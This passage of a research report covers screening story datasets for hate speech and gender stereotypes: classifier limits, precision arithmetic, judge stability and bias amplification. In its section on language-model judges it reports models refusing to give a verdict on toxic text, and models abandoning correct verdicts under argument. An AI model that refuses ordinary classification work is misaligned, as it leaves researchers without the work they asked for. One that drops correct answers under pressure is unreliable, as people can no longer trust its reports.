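Many tools read only the beginning of a long text. Perspective API scores the first 501 characters, roughly the first eighth of an average WritingPrompts story, though its documentation doesn't mention this limit. Anything a villain says after that point would not affect the score. Developers have built many classifiers on BERT, a language model that reads at most 512 tokens. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) gives an average length of 675 tokens for the training stories.

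Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022), in *Trigger Warnings*, ran into this limit when they trained programs to detect violence in fan fiction from AO3. Half of their stories were longer than about 2,100 tokens, and a few very long ones raised the average to 8,000 or more, but BERT processed only 512 tokens of each. In all four of their tests, BERT performed worse than a much older method that only records which words and word pairs occur anywhere in the story. They attribute this result to the text that BERT did not process.

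The remedy is to split each story into passages short enough for the tool, preferably at paragraph breaks and with some overlap to avoid splitting a hateful exchange. The passage scores must then be combined into one result for the story. Averaging them can hide one hateful page in a long, otherwise harmless story. Taking the highest score catches that page but makes long stories more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the tool wrongly flags a share f of harmless passages, and its mistakes are independent, it wrongly flags a harmless story of n passages with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For f = 1%, this is 2% for a story of two passages and 18% for a story of twenty.

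Very short passages make this worse. Bhandari and Brennan (2023), in *Trustworthiness of Children Stories Generated by Large Language Models*, ran Detoxify on single sentences, which works well for comparing groups of stories. If used to flag individual stories, this method would wrongly flag 45% of harmless 60-sentence stories at the same 1% error rate. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same stories, so the true figures would be lower, but long stories would still get more false flags than short ones. A vetter can compensate by requiring two high-scoring passages before flagging a long story, or by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

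Another problem is that adding up scores across categories can hide hate speech that falls in only one. Arnett and colleagues trained their own classifier, Celadon, on their five scales, and they class a text as seriously toxic if its scores add up to 7 or more. A text that openly promotes hatred of one race and has no other faults scores 3, which puts it in their "mild" class. They chose lenient rules because they had little text to spare, but someone looking for hate speech should flag any text that scores 3 in a single category other than violence.

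### Thresholds and a worked example

A lower threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often choose a threshold such as 0.7 without giving a reason, or don't report the one they used. Jigsaw adjusts Perspective API's scores to a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, which isn't true of any real story collection. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance that a story is toxic, though users tend to read it that way.

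If the scores were perfectly accurate for such a half-and-half dataset, a text with a score of 0.99 would be 99 times as likely to be toxic as not. In a dataset where only 1% of the texts are toxic, there are 99 harmless texts for every toxic one. This cancels the factor of 99, so a text with the same score would have a 50% chance of being toxic. A text with a score of 0.9 would have a chance of about 8%.

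The same arithmetic applies to a whole dataset. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that 1% of the 272,600 training stories in WritingPrompts are hateful, which is 2,726 stories. Suppose a tool has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of the harmless stories. It would catch 2,453 hateful stories and miss 273. It would also flag 13,494 of the 269,874 harmless stories. Only 15% of the roughly 15,950 flagged stories would be hateful.

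Suppose a stricter tool, such as a guard model with a detailed policy, then checks the full text of each flagged story and keeps 90% of the hateful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 2,880 stories remain, and 77% of them are hateful. This second step misses another 245 hateful stories, which lowers recall for the whole procedure to 81%.

This improvement depends on the two tools making different mistakes. If both mistake swearing for hate speech, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors. The last row of the table assumes that the second tool keeps half of the harmless stories that the first one flagged.

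| Stage | Stories still flagged | Hateful among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 15,947 | 2,453 | 15% | 90% |
| Second reading, different mistakes | 2,883 | 2,208 | 77% | 81% |
| Second reading, many of the same mistakes | 8,955 | 2,208 | 25% | 81% |

The first tool's precision also depends heavily on what share of the stories are hateful. It would be 49% if 5% of them were hateful, and below 2% if 0.1% were.

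The assumed 90% recall is generous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test of a toxicity classifier on 4,000 online comments, of which 316 were toxic. The classifier caught 196 of these, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 others, so its precision and recall were both about 62%. A tool with the same error rates would have a precision of 16% on the imagined WritingPrompts, because hateful stories are rarer there than toxic comments were in the test.

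The share of flagged stories is therefore a poor estimate of the share of hateful ones. In the worked example, the first tool flags almost 6% of the stories when 1% are hateful. The gap was smaller in a real sample from *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities that discuss AI. A detector flagged 3.1% of the sample, while people marked 1.8% as toxic.

Arnett and colleagues use a two-stage procedure of this kind to save computing time. Celadon took 5 minutes to process 100,000 samples, while the language model Llama 3.1 took 205 minutes on the same chip. At that speed, Llama could process one passage from every WritingPrompts training story in under ten hours. For a dataset of this size, a vetter can run the slower model on everything and avoid losing stories at the first stage. But processing one passage from each of the 12.6 million works in the AO3 scrape would take 18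 days on a single chip.

### Why fiction is hard

Toxicity classifiers are trained on online comments, where a violent sentence is often a threat, but in a story it may just be part of the plot. Arnett and colleagues ran an existing classifier on their public-domain texts and examined the highest-scoring passages. One passage, which scored 0.99, tells how a drunken man cut his own throat and then killed his mother. It is gruesome but attacks no group, and Arnett and colleagues didn't want to filter out literary writing for describing violence. A Bible passage about which meat a holy people may eat also scored 0.99. A French text about inscriptions on church bells, full of capital letters and scanning errors, scored 0.97.

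These are hand-picked examples from old texts, so they show what kinds of mistake happen, but not how often. Forum fiction has few scanning errors, but some of its fantasy characters use archaic phrases such as "thou shalt not". Arnett and colleagues suspect that archaic language caused the Bible passage's high score, so fantasy could also get mistakenly high scores.

Flagging a story whenever any Perspective API score is high will catch many love stories, because one of the scores is for flirtation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the source of the rescored test prompts, lists flirtation among the API's toxicity labels, though it is scored separately and *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) describes that score as experimental.

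When searching stories for hate speech, it helps to look only at the identity-hate score, which can separate stories that the general toxicity score would lump together. Bhandari and Brennan compared 122 old children's stories, mostly folktales and fairy tales, with 10 published after 2000. The old stories scored higher in every category, and some of their sentences scored as identity hate. No sentence in the modern stories did, and those that scored as threats or insults were often part of the plot. Ten stories are too few to say much about modern children's books.

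The violence detector by Wolska and colleagues is one of the few classifiers trained on amateur fiction. They collected almost 7.9 million works from AO3, where authors can mark a story as containing graphic violence, and used these warnings as labels. Their classifiers reached F1 scores between 0.585 and 0.798. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. For example, a classifier with perfect precision that finds only a tenth of the violent stories has an F1 of 0.18. The best score, 0.798, came from a precision of 77% and a recall of 83%.

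Those figures come from favourable conditions. Wolska and colleagues chose stories that the writers' other tags showed to be clearly violent or clearly not. Violent stories made up 40% of the easier test sets and 20% of the harder ones. On one of the harder sets, their better program had a precision of 62%. If a hate speech detector made errors at the same rates in a dataset where 1% of the stories were hateful, its precision would be about 6%.

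Violence and hate speech can also occur separately, since a story can describe a bloody duel without demeaning anyone, or demean a whole people without any bloodshed. Authors' labels wouldn't work for finding hate speech, because authors who warn readers about gore seldom tag their own prejudices. The same objection applies to *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (2022), which uses AO3's age ratings as labels. Still, this work is evidence that a program can learn something useful from whole amateur stories, given the right kind of labels.

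### False flags on dialect and on minorities

Some screening errors mainly affect the people the screening should protect. Hartmann and colleagues collect evidence that Perspective API too often flags African American English, writing by and about LGBTQ people, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Researchers have found that academic classifiers also flag African American English too often.

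These tools also miss hate that contains no rude words. The dataset *TOXIGEN* consists of about 274,000 short machine-written statements about 13 minority groups, half of them hateful and nearly all without slurs or swearing. Among the examples misjudged by well-known classifiers, a remark that there is a big difference between a Muslim and a terrorist scored 73% toxic, while a proposal to chain up a whole group and force its members into lifelong farm labour scored 2%. *TOXIGEN* presents these examples because the tools failed on them, so they don't show how often the tools fail. But the pattern fits an explanation shared by *TOXIGEN* and other research, that classifiers learn to treat the names of minorities as a warning sign because those names appear so often in attacks in the training comments.

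Careless filtering of a story dataset would therefore remove stories with Black or gay characters more often than others, and would leave the refugee story in place. The problem can be reduced, since additional training on TOXIGEN improved classifiers by 7 to 19% on three sets of implicit hate written by people. A vetter can test for it by changing only a character's group in some harmless passages and comparing the scores. Dialogue in dialect needs a similar test, comparing its scores with those for the same content in standard English.

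Other languages need their own checks, and the AO3 scrape contains more than 40. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

### How far to trust a language model as judge

Language models can track a plot, so they seem well suited to judging whether a story endorses its villain, but the choice of model can change how much hate a vetter finds. In 2024, Arnett and colleagues compared toxicity ratings from three models with human ratings. GPT-3.5 tended to rate texts as less toxic than people did, Claude 3 Haiku tended to rate them as more toxic and refused most often, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human ratings. The comparison used only 15 human-rated samples, and newer models have since replaced all three.

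A program that searches stories for hate speech may wrongly count a model's refusal as a verdict. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a small Llama model that was asked to judge a sentence excusing rape and replied that it could not generate toxic text, instead of giving a verdict. A vetter should count refusals separately and give those stories to a person, since the worst stories may be the most likely to cause refusals. In another of the paper's examples, a model did give a verdict, but it judged the claim that science is a male endeavour to be non-toxic because the text was "discussing a scientific idea".

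*Jagged Judges* (2026) is the most thorough recent test of how stable models' verdicts are. Researchers at Meta had nine leading models judge texts for safety, toxicity and other qualities. When the researchers repeated a question with trivial changes, such as random characters added to the instructions, the models changed 2 to 9% of their verdicts. They changed 25 to 71% in response to scripted objections, and 62 to 91% when another language model argued with them. Where the researchers knew the right answer, most of the changes were from right to wrong.

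The rates for an ordinary set of stories should be lower, because the researchers deliberately picked texts on which judges were likely to be unsure, and because screening doesn't normally involve arguing with the judge. Adding such an argument is risky, for instance by asking the model "are you sure?" after each flag to try to remove false alarms. On the TOXIGEN statements, mild doubt alone changed 19% of the yes-or-no verdicts. It is better to have several models judge each story independently. In the Meta study, the size of the majority among the judges was the best predictor that took little compute of which verdicts would change, so a person should read the stories on which the models disagree.

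Models can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. If every model classifies the refugee story as a sad tale about a village, repeating the question won't reveal the mistake.

### Reading the samples

Precision is easy to estimate. If a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen flagged stories and finds 30 hateful ones, precision is about 15%, give or take five percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the hateful stories that the tool missed. In the worked example, there are 273 of these among about 256,650 unflagged stories, or about one in 940. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged stories will probably find none. But that result would also be consistent with up to 1% of the unflagged stories being hateful, or about 2,570 stories, which is more than the tool caught.

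Reviewers should therefore add deliberately chosen stories to the random sample of unflagged ones. The stories most likely to contain hate speech that the tool missed are those that scored just below the threshold, those that another tool flagged, and those about groups that are frequent targets of hate. Reviewers can use these stories to learn what kinds of hate speech the tool misses, but they can estimate how much it misses only from the random sample.

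At least two people should judge each story in the sample without seeing each other's answers. Raw agreement is misleading when hate is rare, because two people who each label 1% of the stories as hateful at random will agree on about 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for the two random labellers and 1 for perfect agreement. *Combating Toxic Language* treats values above 0.7 as substantial agreement and recommends reviewers with different backgrounds. If kappa is low, the policy is probably too vague, and rewriting it will help more than changing the tool. It makes sense to decide which stories to remove, label or rewrite only after this reading.

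### No direct measurement so far

There seems to be no published measurement of how much hate speech WritingPrompts or any large collection of fan fiction contains, though a less visible one may exist. The closest is an experiment in *Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022), which had two language models continue 5,000 prompts from WritingPrompts and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API. It did not measure hate speech or score the stories written by Reddit users.

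*Combating Toxic Language* lists WritingPrompts in a table of toxicity datasets, with 300,000 entries and "Toxicity detection API" as the annotation method, but the stories have no toxicity labels. The entry appears to refer to the experiment by Xu and colleagues, which did not measure toxicity in the dataset itself.

Figures for chatbot requests don't measure hate speech in forum stories either. Of the WildChat prompts that Deshmukh and colleagues identified as story requests, 67.9% are labeled toxic in WildChat, compared with 33.7% of all its English prompts of at least 20 words. The label also covers sexual content, and the prompts come from chatbot users, not forum authors.

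A small team could produce a better estimate than any of these by reading 1,000 randomly chosen WritingPrompts stories, which would take one person about 50 hours. If 10 of the stories were hateful, the true share would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%.

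## Measuring gender stereotypes in the stories

A stereotype is a pattern across many stories, so a program that scores one passage at a time will usually miss it. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) contrasts "Women are weak", which is openly prejudiced, with "women cry", which only hints at weakness. Fiction is subtler still because it seldom contains claims about women in general. A sentence such as "Anna cried" suggests a stereotype only if the women in a dataset cry much more than the men.

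Hate-speech classifiers miss most stereotypes, even when they are spelled out. For *Social Bias Probing* (2023), Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues collected 11,349 stereotypes that annotators had found implied in abusive social media posts, such as the claim that a group "are all terrorists". A hate-speech classifier flagged 974 of them, or about 9%. This may overstate the failure, since the statements did not name the group and nobody had labelled which of them were hateful. *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) reports that toxicity scores could not separate sexist from non-sexist sentences, and that scores for stereotyping did better. But both kinds of score apply to one sentence at a time, so anyone vetting the stories has to count stereotypes across them.

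### From sentences to rates

An invented passage shows how the counting works: "Mara dodged the first blow. She was tired, and her angry brother would not wait."

The program first finds the characters and groups the words that refer to each one (coreference resolution). "Mara", "she" and "her" form one group, and "brother" belongs to another. The program then assigns each character a gender from pronouns or from nouns such as "brother". Next, a parser, which works out the grammar of each sentence, finds the verbs and adjectives attached to each character. Mara gets "dodge" and "tired", and her brother gets "angry". A word list maps these words to categories, with "dodge" counted as active and "tired" as weak. For each gender, the program divides each category's count by the number of times characters of that gender appear, then compares the rates for men and women.

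Dividing by the number of times each gender is mentioned matters because men usually appear more often. If a dataset mentions men 1.24 times as often as women, and weak words describe men 1,240 times and women 1,000 times, the raw counts make men look weaker even though weak words describe both at the same rate.

Free software can do much of this. *The Project Dialogism Novel Corpus* (2022) describes BookNLP, a tool for English literature that finds characters, links mentions of the same character and infers each character's gender from the words used to refer to them. In a thesis on identity in fan fiction, Yoder adapted similar tools to the genre's informal prose and tested them. Linking mentions, known as coreference resolution, becomes less accurate as texts get longer, but most WritingPrompts stories are short.

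### Men and women on Wattpad

The best-known study of gender stereotypes in amateur fiction is *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016), in which Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein analysed 1.8 billion words of stories from Wattpad. The site supplied about 600,000 randomly chosen stories in twenty genres, by more than 500,000 writers.

To simplify the search for characters, the researchers counted only verbs whose subject was "he" or "she". For adjectives, they also used nouns such as "mother" and "brother". This avoids most coreference errors but misses every sentence whose subject is a character's name, such as "Mara dodged the first blow". They still collected 42 million actions and 4.3 million adjectives.

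Fast and colleagues built their word list around sixteen categories, mostly taken from earlier research on films, television and other media. They paid online workers to judge how strongly each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives related to each category. Three people judged each word, and the researchers added it to a category if at least two called it "related" or "strongly related". The list cost $630 to make.

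The stories contained 1.24 male pronouns for every female one. The ratio was similar for female authors (1.25) and male authors (1.23). It was highest in fan fiction, at 1.45, while fantasy had slightly more female pronouns than male ones.

After correcting for this imbalance, Fast and colleagues found that female characters were more often weak (odds ratio 1.73), submissive (1.66), childish (1.54) and afraid (1.46). Male characters were more often strong (2.02), arrogant (1.30) and sexual (1.22).

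An odds ratio compares the odds of something in two groups. If, for example, 173 of every 10,000 words about women and 100 of every 10,000 words about men are weak words, the odds are 173 to 9,827 for women and 100 to 9,900 for men. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.74. For rare words, this is almost the same as dividing the rates, which gives 1.73. Fast and colleagues divided average rates, though they call the results odds ratios. Their figure for "weak" therefore means that weak words describe women 1.73 times as often as men, relative to how often each gender appears. It does not mean that most of the women are weak, since the ratio can be this high even when weak words make up under 2% of the words about women, as in the invented example.

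All sixteen differences were statistically significant, but with this much text even a trivial difference would be. Women were described as more "emotional" than men by a ratio of only 1.03, which no reader would notice. Contrary to the usual stereotype, words for beauty described men slightly more often than women (1.06). The large differences were also the consistent ones, with men described as stronger and women as weaker, more submissive, more childish and more afraid in all twenty genres.

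Male and female authors wrote nearly the same stereotypes. Fast and colleagues calculated how strongly each common verb and adjective was associated with male or female characters, separately for male and female authors. The correlation between the two sets of figures was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match. For example, male characters punched 2.13 times as often as female characters in stories by male authors, and 2.0 times as often in stories by female authors. Balancing a dataset between male and female authors would therefore probably change the stereotypes in it very little.

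The word list is the weakest part of the method. "Sick" and "tired" count as weak, so a heroine who is sick of taking orders would add to the evidence that women are weak. "Rich" and "royal" count as dominant, so a prince described as royal would count as dominant however he behaves. Such errors matter less if they affect both genders equally, but they may not. A vetter should read a few hundred of the sentences used to calculate a ratio before trusting it.

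### What happens when developers keep the popular stories

Fast and colleagues also tested whether stereotypes are associated with high ratings. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether a story's rating was above or below the median. The model used only 32 numbers per story, the rates of the sixteen categories for male and for female characters. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Genre and story length, which the model did not include, may explain part of its accuracy.

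The rate of each trait gets a coefficient, which is positive if more of that trait goes with a higher story rating when the other rates stay the same. Sexual men (2.03) and arrogant men (1.45) had the largest positive coefficients, and strong women (−0.96) had the most negative. But weak, afraid, dependent and emotional women also went with low ratings, as did strong men, while sexual, violent and angry women went with high ones. The coefficient for submissive women was positive but close to zero (0.02). Fast and colleagues call the overall results mixed.

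For a training set, the difference between how male and female characters' traits relate to story ratings matters more than either relationship alone. Weak female characters were associated with lower ratings (−0.34), but the association was stronger for weak male characters (−0.63). Keeping only high-rated stories might therefore leave fewer weak characters of both genders and still make weakness more typical of women. The table applies this reasoning to ten categories.

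| Trait | More typical of | Odds ratio | Rating coefficient, men | Rating coefficient, women | Likely gap in high-rated stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Men | 2.02 | −0.51 | −0.96 | Wider |
| Sexual | Men | 1.22 | 2.03 | 1.24 | Wider |
| Active | Men | 1.17 | 0.90 | −0.03 | Wider |
| Violent | Men | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.46 | Wider |
| Angry | Men | 1.05 | 0.56 | 0.20 | Wider |
| Weak | Women | 1.73 | −0.63 | −0.34 | Wider |
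| Childish | Women | 1.54 | 0.42 | −0.21 | Narrower |
| Hysterical | Women | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.57 | About the same |
| Domestic | Women | 1.16 | −0.66 | −0.57 | Slightly wider |
| Emotional | Women | 1.03 | 0.12 | −0.44 | Narrower |

The last column is an inference from the coefficients, not a measurement by Fast and colleagues. It assumes that the coefficients for men and women are on comparable scales. If the inference is right, selecting stories by ratings would strengthen more of these stereotypes than it would weaken.

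Applying this to Reddit requires a further inference, since the two sites have different readers and r/WritingPrompts rewards short stories that answer a premise. Nobody seems to have tested whether upvotes there correlate with gender stereotypes. The closest evidence is in *LitBench*, for which Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from the forum to see why one story in each pair had more upvotes. The winners often had a twist or surprising humour. One winner was a dark comedy about a woman and her powerful captor, but we can't tell from a single story how often such stories win.

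The question matters because researchers often select stories by upvotes. Damani and colleagues chose their training stories this way, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos filtered by votes. Fein and colleagues dropped every story with fewer than 10 upvotes, then trained models on 43,827 pairs of stories to pick the more popular one in each. The best model's picks matched the Reddit votes 78% of the time. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to predict upvotes to score machine-written stories. If Reddit users do favor stories with a stereotype, such a model could give those stories higher scores too.

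Fein and colleagues removed an irrelevant preference for longer stories from their data. The longer story was the more popular one in 65% of their pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted popularity. Their selection steps include no similar correction for the portrayal of women. A developer could at least calculate the gender ratios before and after filtering by votes, which takes little work once the counting program exists.

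The choice of popularity measure matters too. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan's *Beyond Style* reviews research on the fan fiction site AO3, including a study that compared stories' views with their likes per view. Easy stories with predictable plots received more views, but harder and less predictable stories received more likes per view. The second measure penalises explicit stories, because a reader can view a story many times but like it only once. Selecting stories by views or by likes per view would therefore produce quite different training sets, and perhaps different stereotypes.

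### People and GPT-3.5 on the same prompts

*The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* directly measures gender stereotypes in WritingPrompts by comparing the human stories in the training set with 206,226 stories that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote for the same prompts. It treats the most-mentioned character as the protagonist, and counts the protagonist as female if all the character's pronouns are feminine and male if all are masculine.

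The study uses six scales instead of sixteen categories. Valence runs from negative to positive, arousal from passive to active, and dominance and power from weak to strong. The other two measure how closely the words about a character relate to appearance and to intellect.

The longest word list in the study has about 20,000 entries, but some words in the stories are not on any list. The study scores those words with word vectors, which are series of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. For power, the program averages the vectors of known powerful words and subtracts the average for known weak words. The result is a direction that runs from weak to powerful, and the score of any other word is the cosine of the angle between its vector and this direction. A word like "timid" can therefore count as weak even if it is not on the list.

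The table gives average scores for third-person stories. Zero is the average for all the stories, both human-written and machine-written, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average. The scores are based on traits that a second program inferred from the sentences. Scores based only on the verbs and adjectives in the text showed largely the same gender differences.

| Scale | Human stories, men | Human stories, women | GPT-3.5 stories, men | GPT-3.5 stories, women |
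|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | −0.43 | −0.38 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Arousal | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.24 | −0.37 |
| Dominance | −0.47 | −0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Power | −0.38 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Appearance | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Intellect | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

In both the human and GPT-3.5 stories, female protagonists are more positive, less active and less powerful than male ones. Words about them relate more to appearance and slightly less to intellect. The gender differences in the human stories are between 0.04 and 0.14 standard deviations, too small to notice by reading a handful of stories. The differences between the human and GPT-3.5 stories are much larger, with GPT-3.5's protagonists of both genders being more positive and more powerful.

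The similar gender differences do not show that GPT-3.5 learned them from WritingPrompts. The study did not train the model, and OpenAI has not published its training data, which may well have included stories from the forum. But the model could have learned the same associations from almost any large collection of fiction. For example, *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) found traditional stereotypes across fictional characters generally, and found that heroic women were more masculine than other female characters.

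The prompts are another possible cause. If a prompt is about a princess in a tower, people and GPT-3.5 will both tend to write about a beautiful woman with little power. The instructions also told the model that it was writing for Reddit and wanted upvotes, so it may have written to suit the forum's presumed tastes. And because the same program scored both sets of stories, any gender bias in it would affect both sets of scores.

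The gender differences are wider in the GPT-3.5 stories on all six scales. This could be bias amplification, but amplification is measured against a model's own training data, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-3.5 was trained on. Testing for amplification would require measuring the same model before and after fine-tuning on WritingPrompts.

### The same hero as a woman

Male and female characters may differ because authors give them different roles in the plot. Fan fiction makes it possible to partly control for this, because some authors rewrite a famous male character as a woman. Chen and Yan's *When the Hero Becomes a Girl* compares 415 AO3 stories in which one of five heroes, including Harry Potter, Bilbo Baggins and Tony Stark, is female with 400 in which the hero is male.

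Chen and Yan measured how much more often a word and a version of the hero occur together than chance would predict, on a scale from −1 to 1. "Giggle", "cuddle" and "cook" were among the verbs most typical of the female versions, with scores of about 0.13. "Say", "dive" and "lounge" were the most typical of the male versions, with scores of 0.08 or less. They conclude that writers change the hero's behaviour and personality as well as the body.

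The words typical of the female versions include several from sex scenes, so those stories may simply contain more romance. Chen and Yan also mostly chose the best-liked stories for each hero, so the results may reflect readers' taste as much as authors' habits.

Some evidence about fan fiction does not point towards stereotypes. Milli and Bamman, in *Beyond Canonical Texts*, found that fan fiction and the original works give female characters different amounts of attention. Jacobsen and Kristensen-McLachlan, in *Admiration and Frustration*, report that the difference favours women. This is compatible with Wattpad's fan fiction having 1.45 male pronouns for every female one, since the original works may have an even higher ratio.

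### What pronouns and verbs leave out

Pronouns are an unreliable way to measure gender. A narrator who says "I" has no gendered pronoun, so first-person protagonists, who are common on r/WritingPrompts, are left out of the comparison. "They" may refer to one non-binary person or to a group. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* puts a protagonist in a large category called "Other" when the words grouped under that character include both "he" and "she", often because the program has mixed references to two characters.

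Counting also leaves out the plot. A woman who trembles, hides and finally kills the dragon scores as afraid for most of the story. Fast and colleagues point out that a reader learns something different about gender when an independent woman dies after leading a rebellion than when a submissive beauty dies.

Neugarten (2025), in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*, tested the accuracy of Riveter, a tool that scores characters for power and agency according to the verbs around them. Neugarten ran it on 745 AO3 stories about Hades, the Greek god of the underworld, and Persephone, whom he abducts. Characters called "he" scored higher on both measures than characters called "she". Neugarten then checked one 551-word story by hand and judged 89% of the agency scores but only 57% of the power scores to be right.

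Riveter treated "He shakes his head" as a use of power over the head. It also missed the story's central question, which is whether Hades dragged Persephone down or she chose to go. Neugarten picked this story because it was difficult, so the tool probably does better on average. A vetter could use a language model to judge who drives the plot, after testing the model on stories that people have already judged.

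### Race, religion, disability and sexuality

Gender is the easiest trait to study because English marks it in pronouns. Race has no such marker, and writers often leave it out. In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), a study of crowdsourced stories, writers could report their characters' race in an optional part of a questionnaire. All of them did, marking about 75% of the main characters as White and 7% as Black, but the stories did not reflect the racial diversity in these answers. One participant commented, "Didn't imagine any race." A program could not have recovered the answers from the stories. It could compare only the characters whose race the text mentions, and those may be unusual.

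There is a little more research on sexuality. *Capturing Differences in Character Representations Between Communities* (Kang, 2024) found that Harry Potter stories on AO3 describe a male character in more feminine terms when his romance is with another man. *Admiration and Frustration* cites a study of fan fiction about Greek myths in which stories about heterosexual couples were more likely to contain violence than stories about other couples. *The queer Hero versus the Fool bias of the queer trait* (2026) covers many more characters, but from television, film and literature. It reports that heroic characters tend to be straight and adventurous and geekish ones tend to be queer, and it warns against "blindly training on many-authored story corpora".

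There seems to be no comparable study of religion or disability in amateur fiction. Religion may deserve attention first, because Marchiori Manerba and colleagues found that language models' treatment of groups varied most between religions. They tested five families of models, including GPT-2, on the same stereotypes with different groups inserted. A vetter could begin with the stories that mention a mosque, a synagogue or a wheelchair, have people mark which characters belong to the group being studied, and then count the verbs and adjectives used for those characters, as for gender. The counts will be small, so a few hundred stories may reveal only the largest differences.

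## What a fine-tuned model repeats and what it exaggerates

A model trained on stereotyped stories may repeat the stereotypes, portraying women as about as weak as they are in its training data. It may also exaggerate the stereotypes, which is called bias amplification. Finally, hostility may spread beyond fiction, so that a model trained on stories about cruel characters gives cruel answers to people who ask about their health or their car. These three claims need different kinds of evidence, and the evidence for repetition is much better than for the other two.

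### Repetition in seven decades of bestsellers

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019 and sorted them by decade. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B separately on each decade, producing seven versions of each model. To check that the training had worked, they measured the overlap between the names of people and places in the output and those in the 1950s novels. For Llama, the overlap rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 23% afterwards.

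They then gave every version a set of unfinished sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". They collected 50 completions of each sentence and had GPT-4 sort them by the group mentioned. The table shows four results for Llama.

| Novels from the | CEO is a woman | CEO is a man | Person defacing a monument is Muslim | Mathematician is Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 22% | 28% |
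| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 18% | 28% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 36% | 22% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 26% | 28% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 38% | 14% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 48% | 6% |

All seven versions of Llama started from the same base model, so the differences between them must come from the books or from chance. Chance could explain some of them. With 50 answers per decade, the rise from 8% to 22% means 11 women instead of 4, and two identical models would differ by that much perhaps one time in fifteen. The three prompts in the table were also selected from 21. Answers that link Islam to vandalism rose more, from 11 to 24, which is harder to explain by chance. Madhusudan and colleagues report that the other two models showed consistent trends.

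The 1950s novels contain no CEOs, so the model trained on them must have based its answers on something more general in the books, such as who gives orders, or on what it had learned before fine-tuning. A search of those novels for female executives would have found nothing worrying, but the books could still have influenced how the model writes about executives. A vetter therefore can't assume that a model is unaffected on a subject just because the training stories never mention it.

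Fine-tuning on the same novels had different effects on how often the three models mentioned religions and racial groups. Compared with its base model, Llama mentioned Christianity and Islam less often, and white and Asian people more often. Gemini mentioned both religions and white people more often, and Asian people less often. Mixtral mentioned Christianity and Asian people more often, and Islam and white people less often.

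Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the models nevertheless ended up alike, which would mean that the books shaped the final stereotypes more than the base models did. The models did give similar answers on some prompts. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 73% of Gemini's answers, 69% of Llama's and 72% of Mixtral's, but this stereotype is so common that the base models may have agreed on it already. On other prompts the models differed a lot. The top physics student was a woman in 47% of Gemini's answers and 15% of Mixtral's, and the CEO was a woman in 26% of Gemini's and 10% of Llama's. The differences between decades are better evidence for the influence of the books, because comparing decades within one model keeps the base model the same.

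These novels were professionally edited and mostly written by white authors. A forum dataset instead has hundreds of thousands of short pieces by many people, whose habits may be more varied or more uniform than those of bestselling novelists. Both kinds of fiction are used to train the model in the same way, by next-word prediction, so forum stories would probably have some effect too, but the size of that effect is unknown.

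### A measure of exaggeration

To show that a model exaggerates a pattern, a researcher has to measure the same thing in the training data and in the output. Let T be the percentage of women in the training data, for example among protagonists, and G the percentage in the generated text. Bias amplification is then

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

The result is how many percentage points further the output is from an even split than the data is. The model exaggerates the imbalance in the data if the result is positive, repeats it if the result is zero, and softens it if the result is negative.

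The idea of bias amplification goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied programs that describe what is happening in a photograph. In one set of training pictures, women were 66% of the people cooking. In new pictures, the trained program labelled 84% of the cooks as women. Measured from an even split of 50%, the amplification is |84 − 50| − |66 − 50| = 34 − 16 = 18 points. The average amplification over all the activities was 5 points.

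The formula does not show when an imbalance reverses. If women are 40% of the protagonists in the data and 60% in the output, it gives zero. Some researchers leave such cases out, and others report the difference G − T, which shows the direction of the change but not whether the output is closer to an even split.

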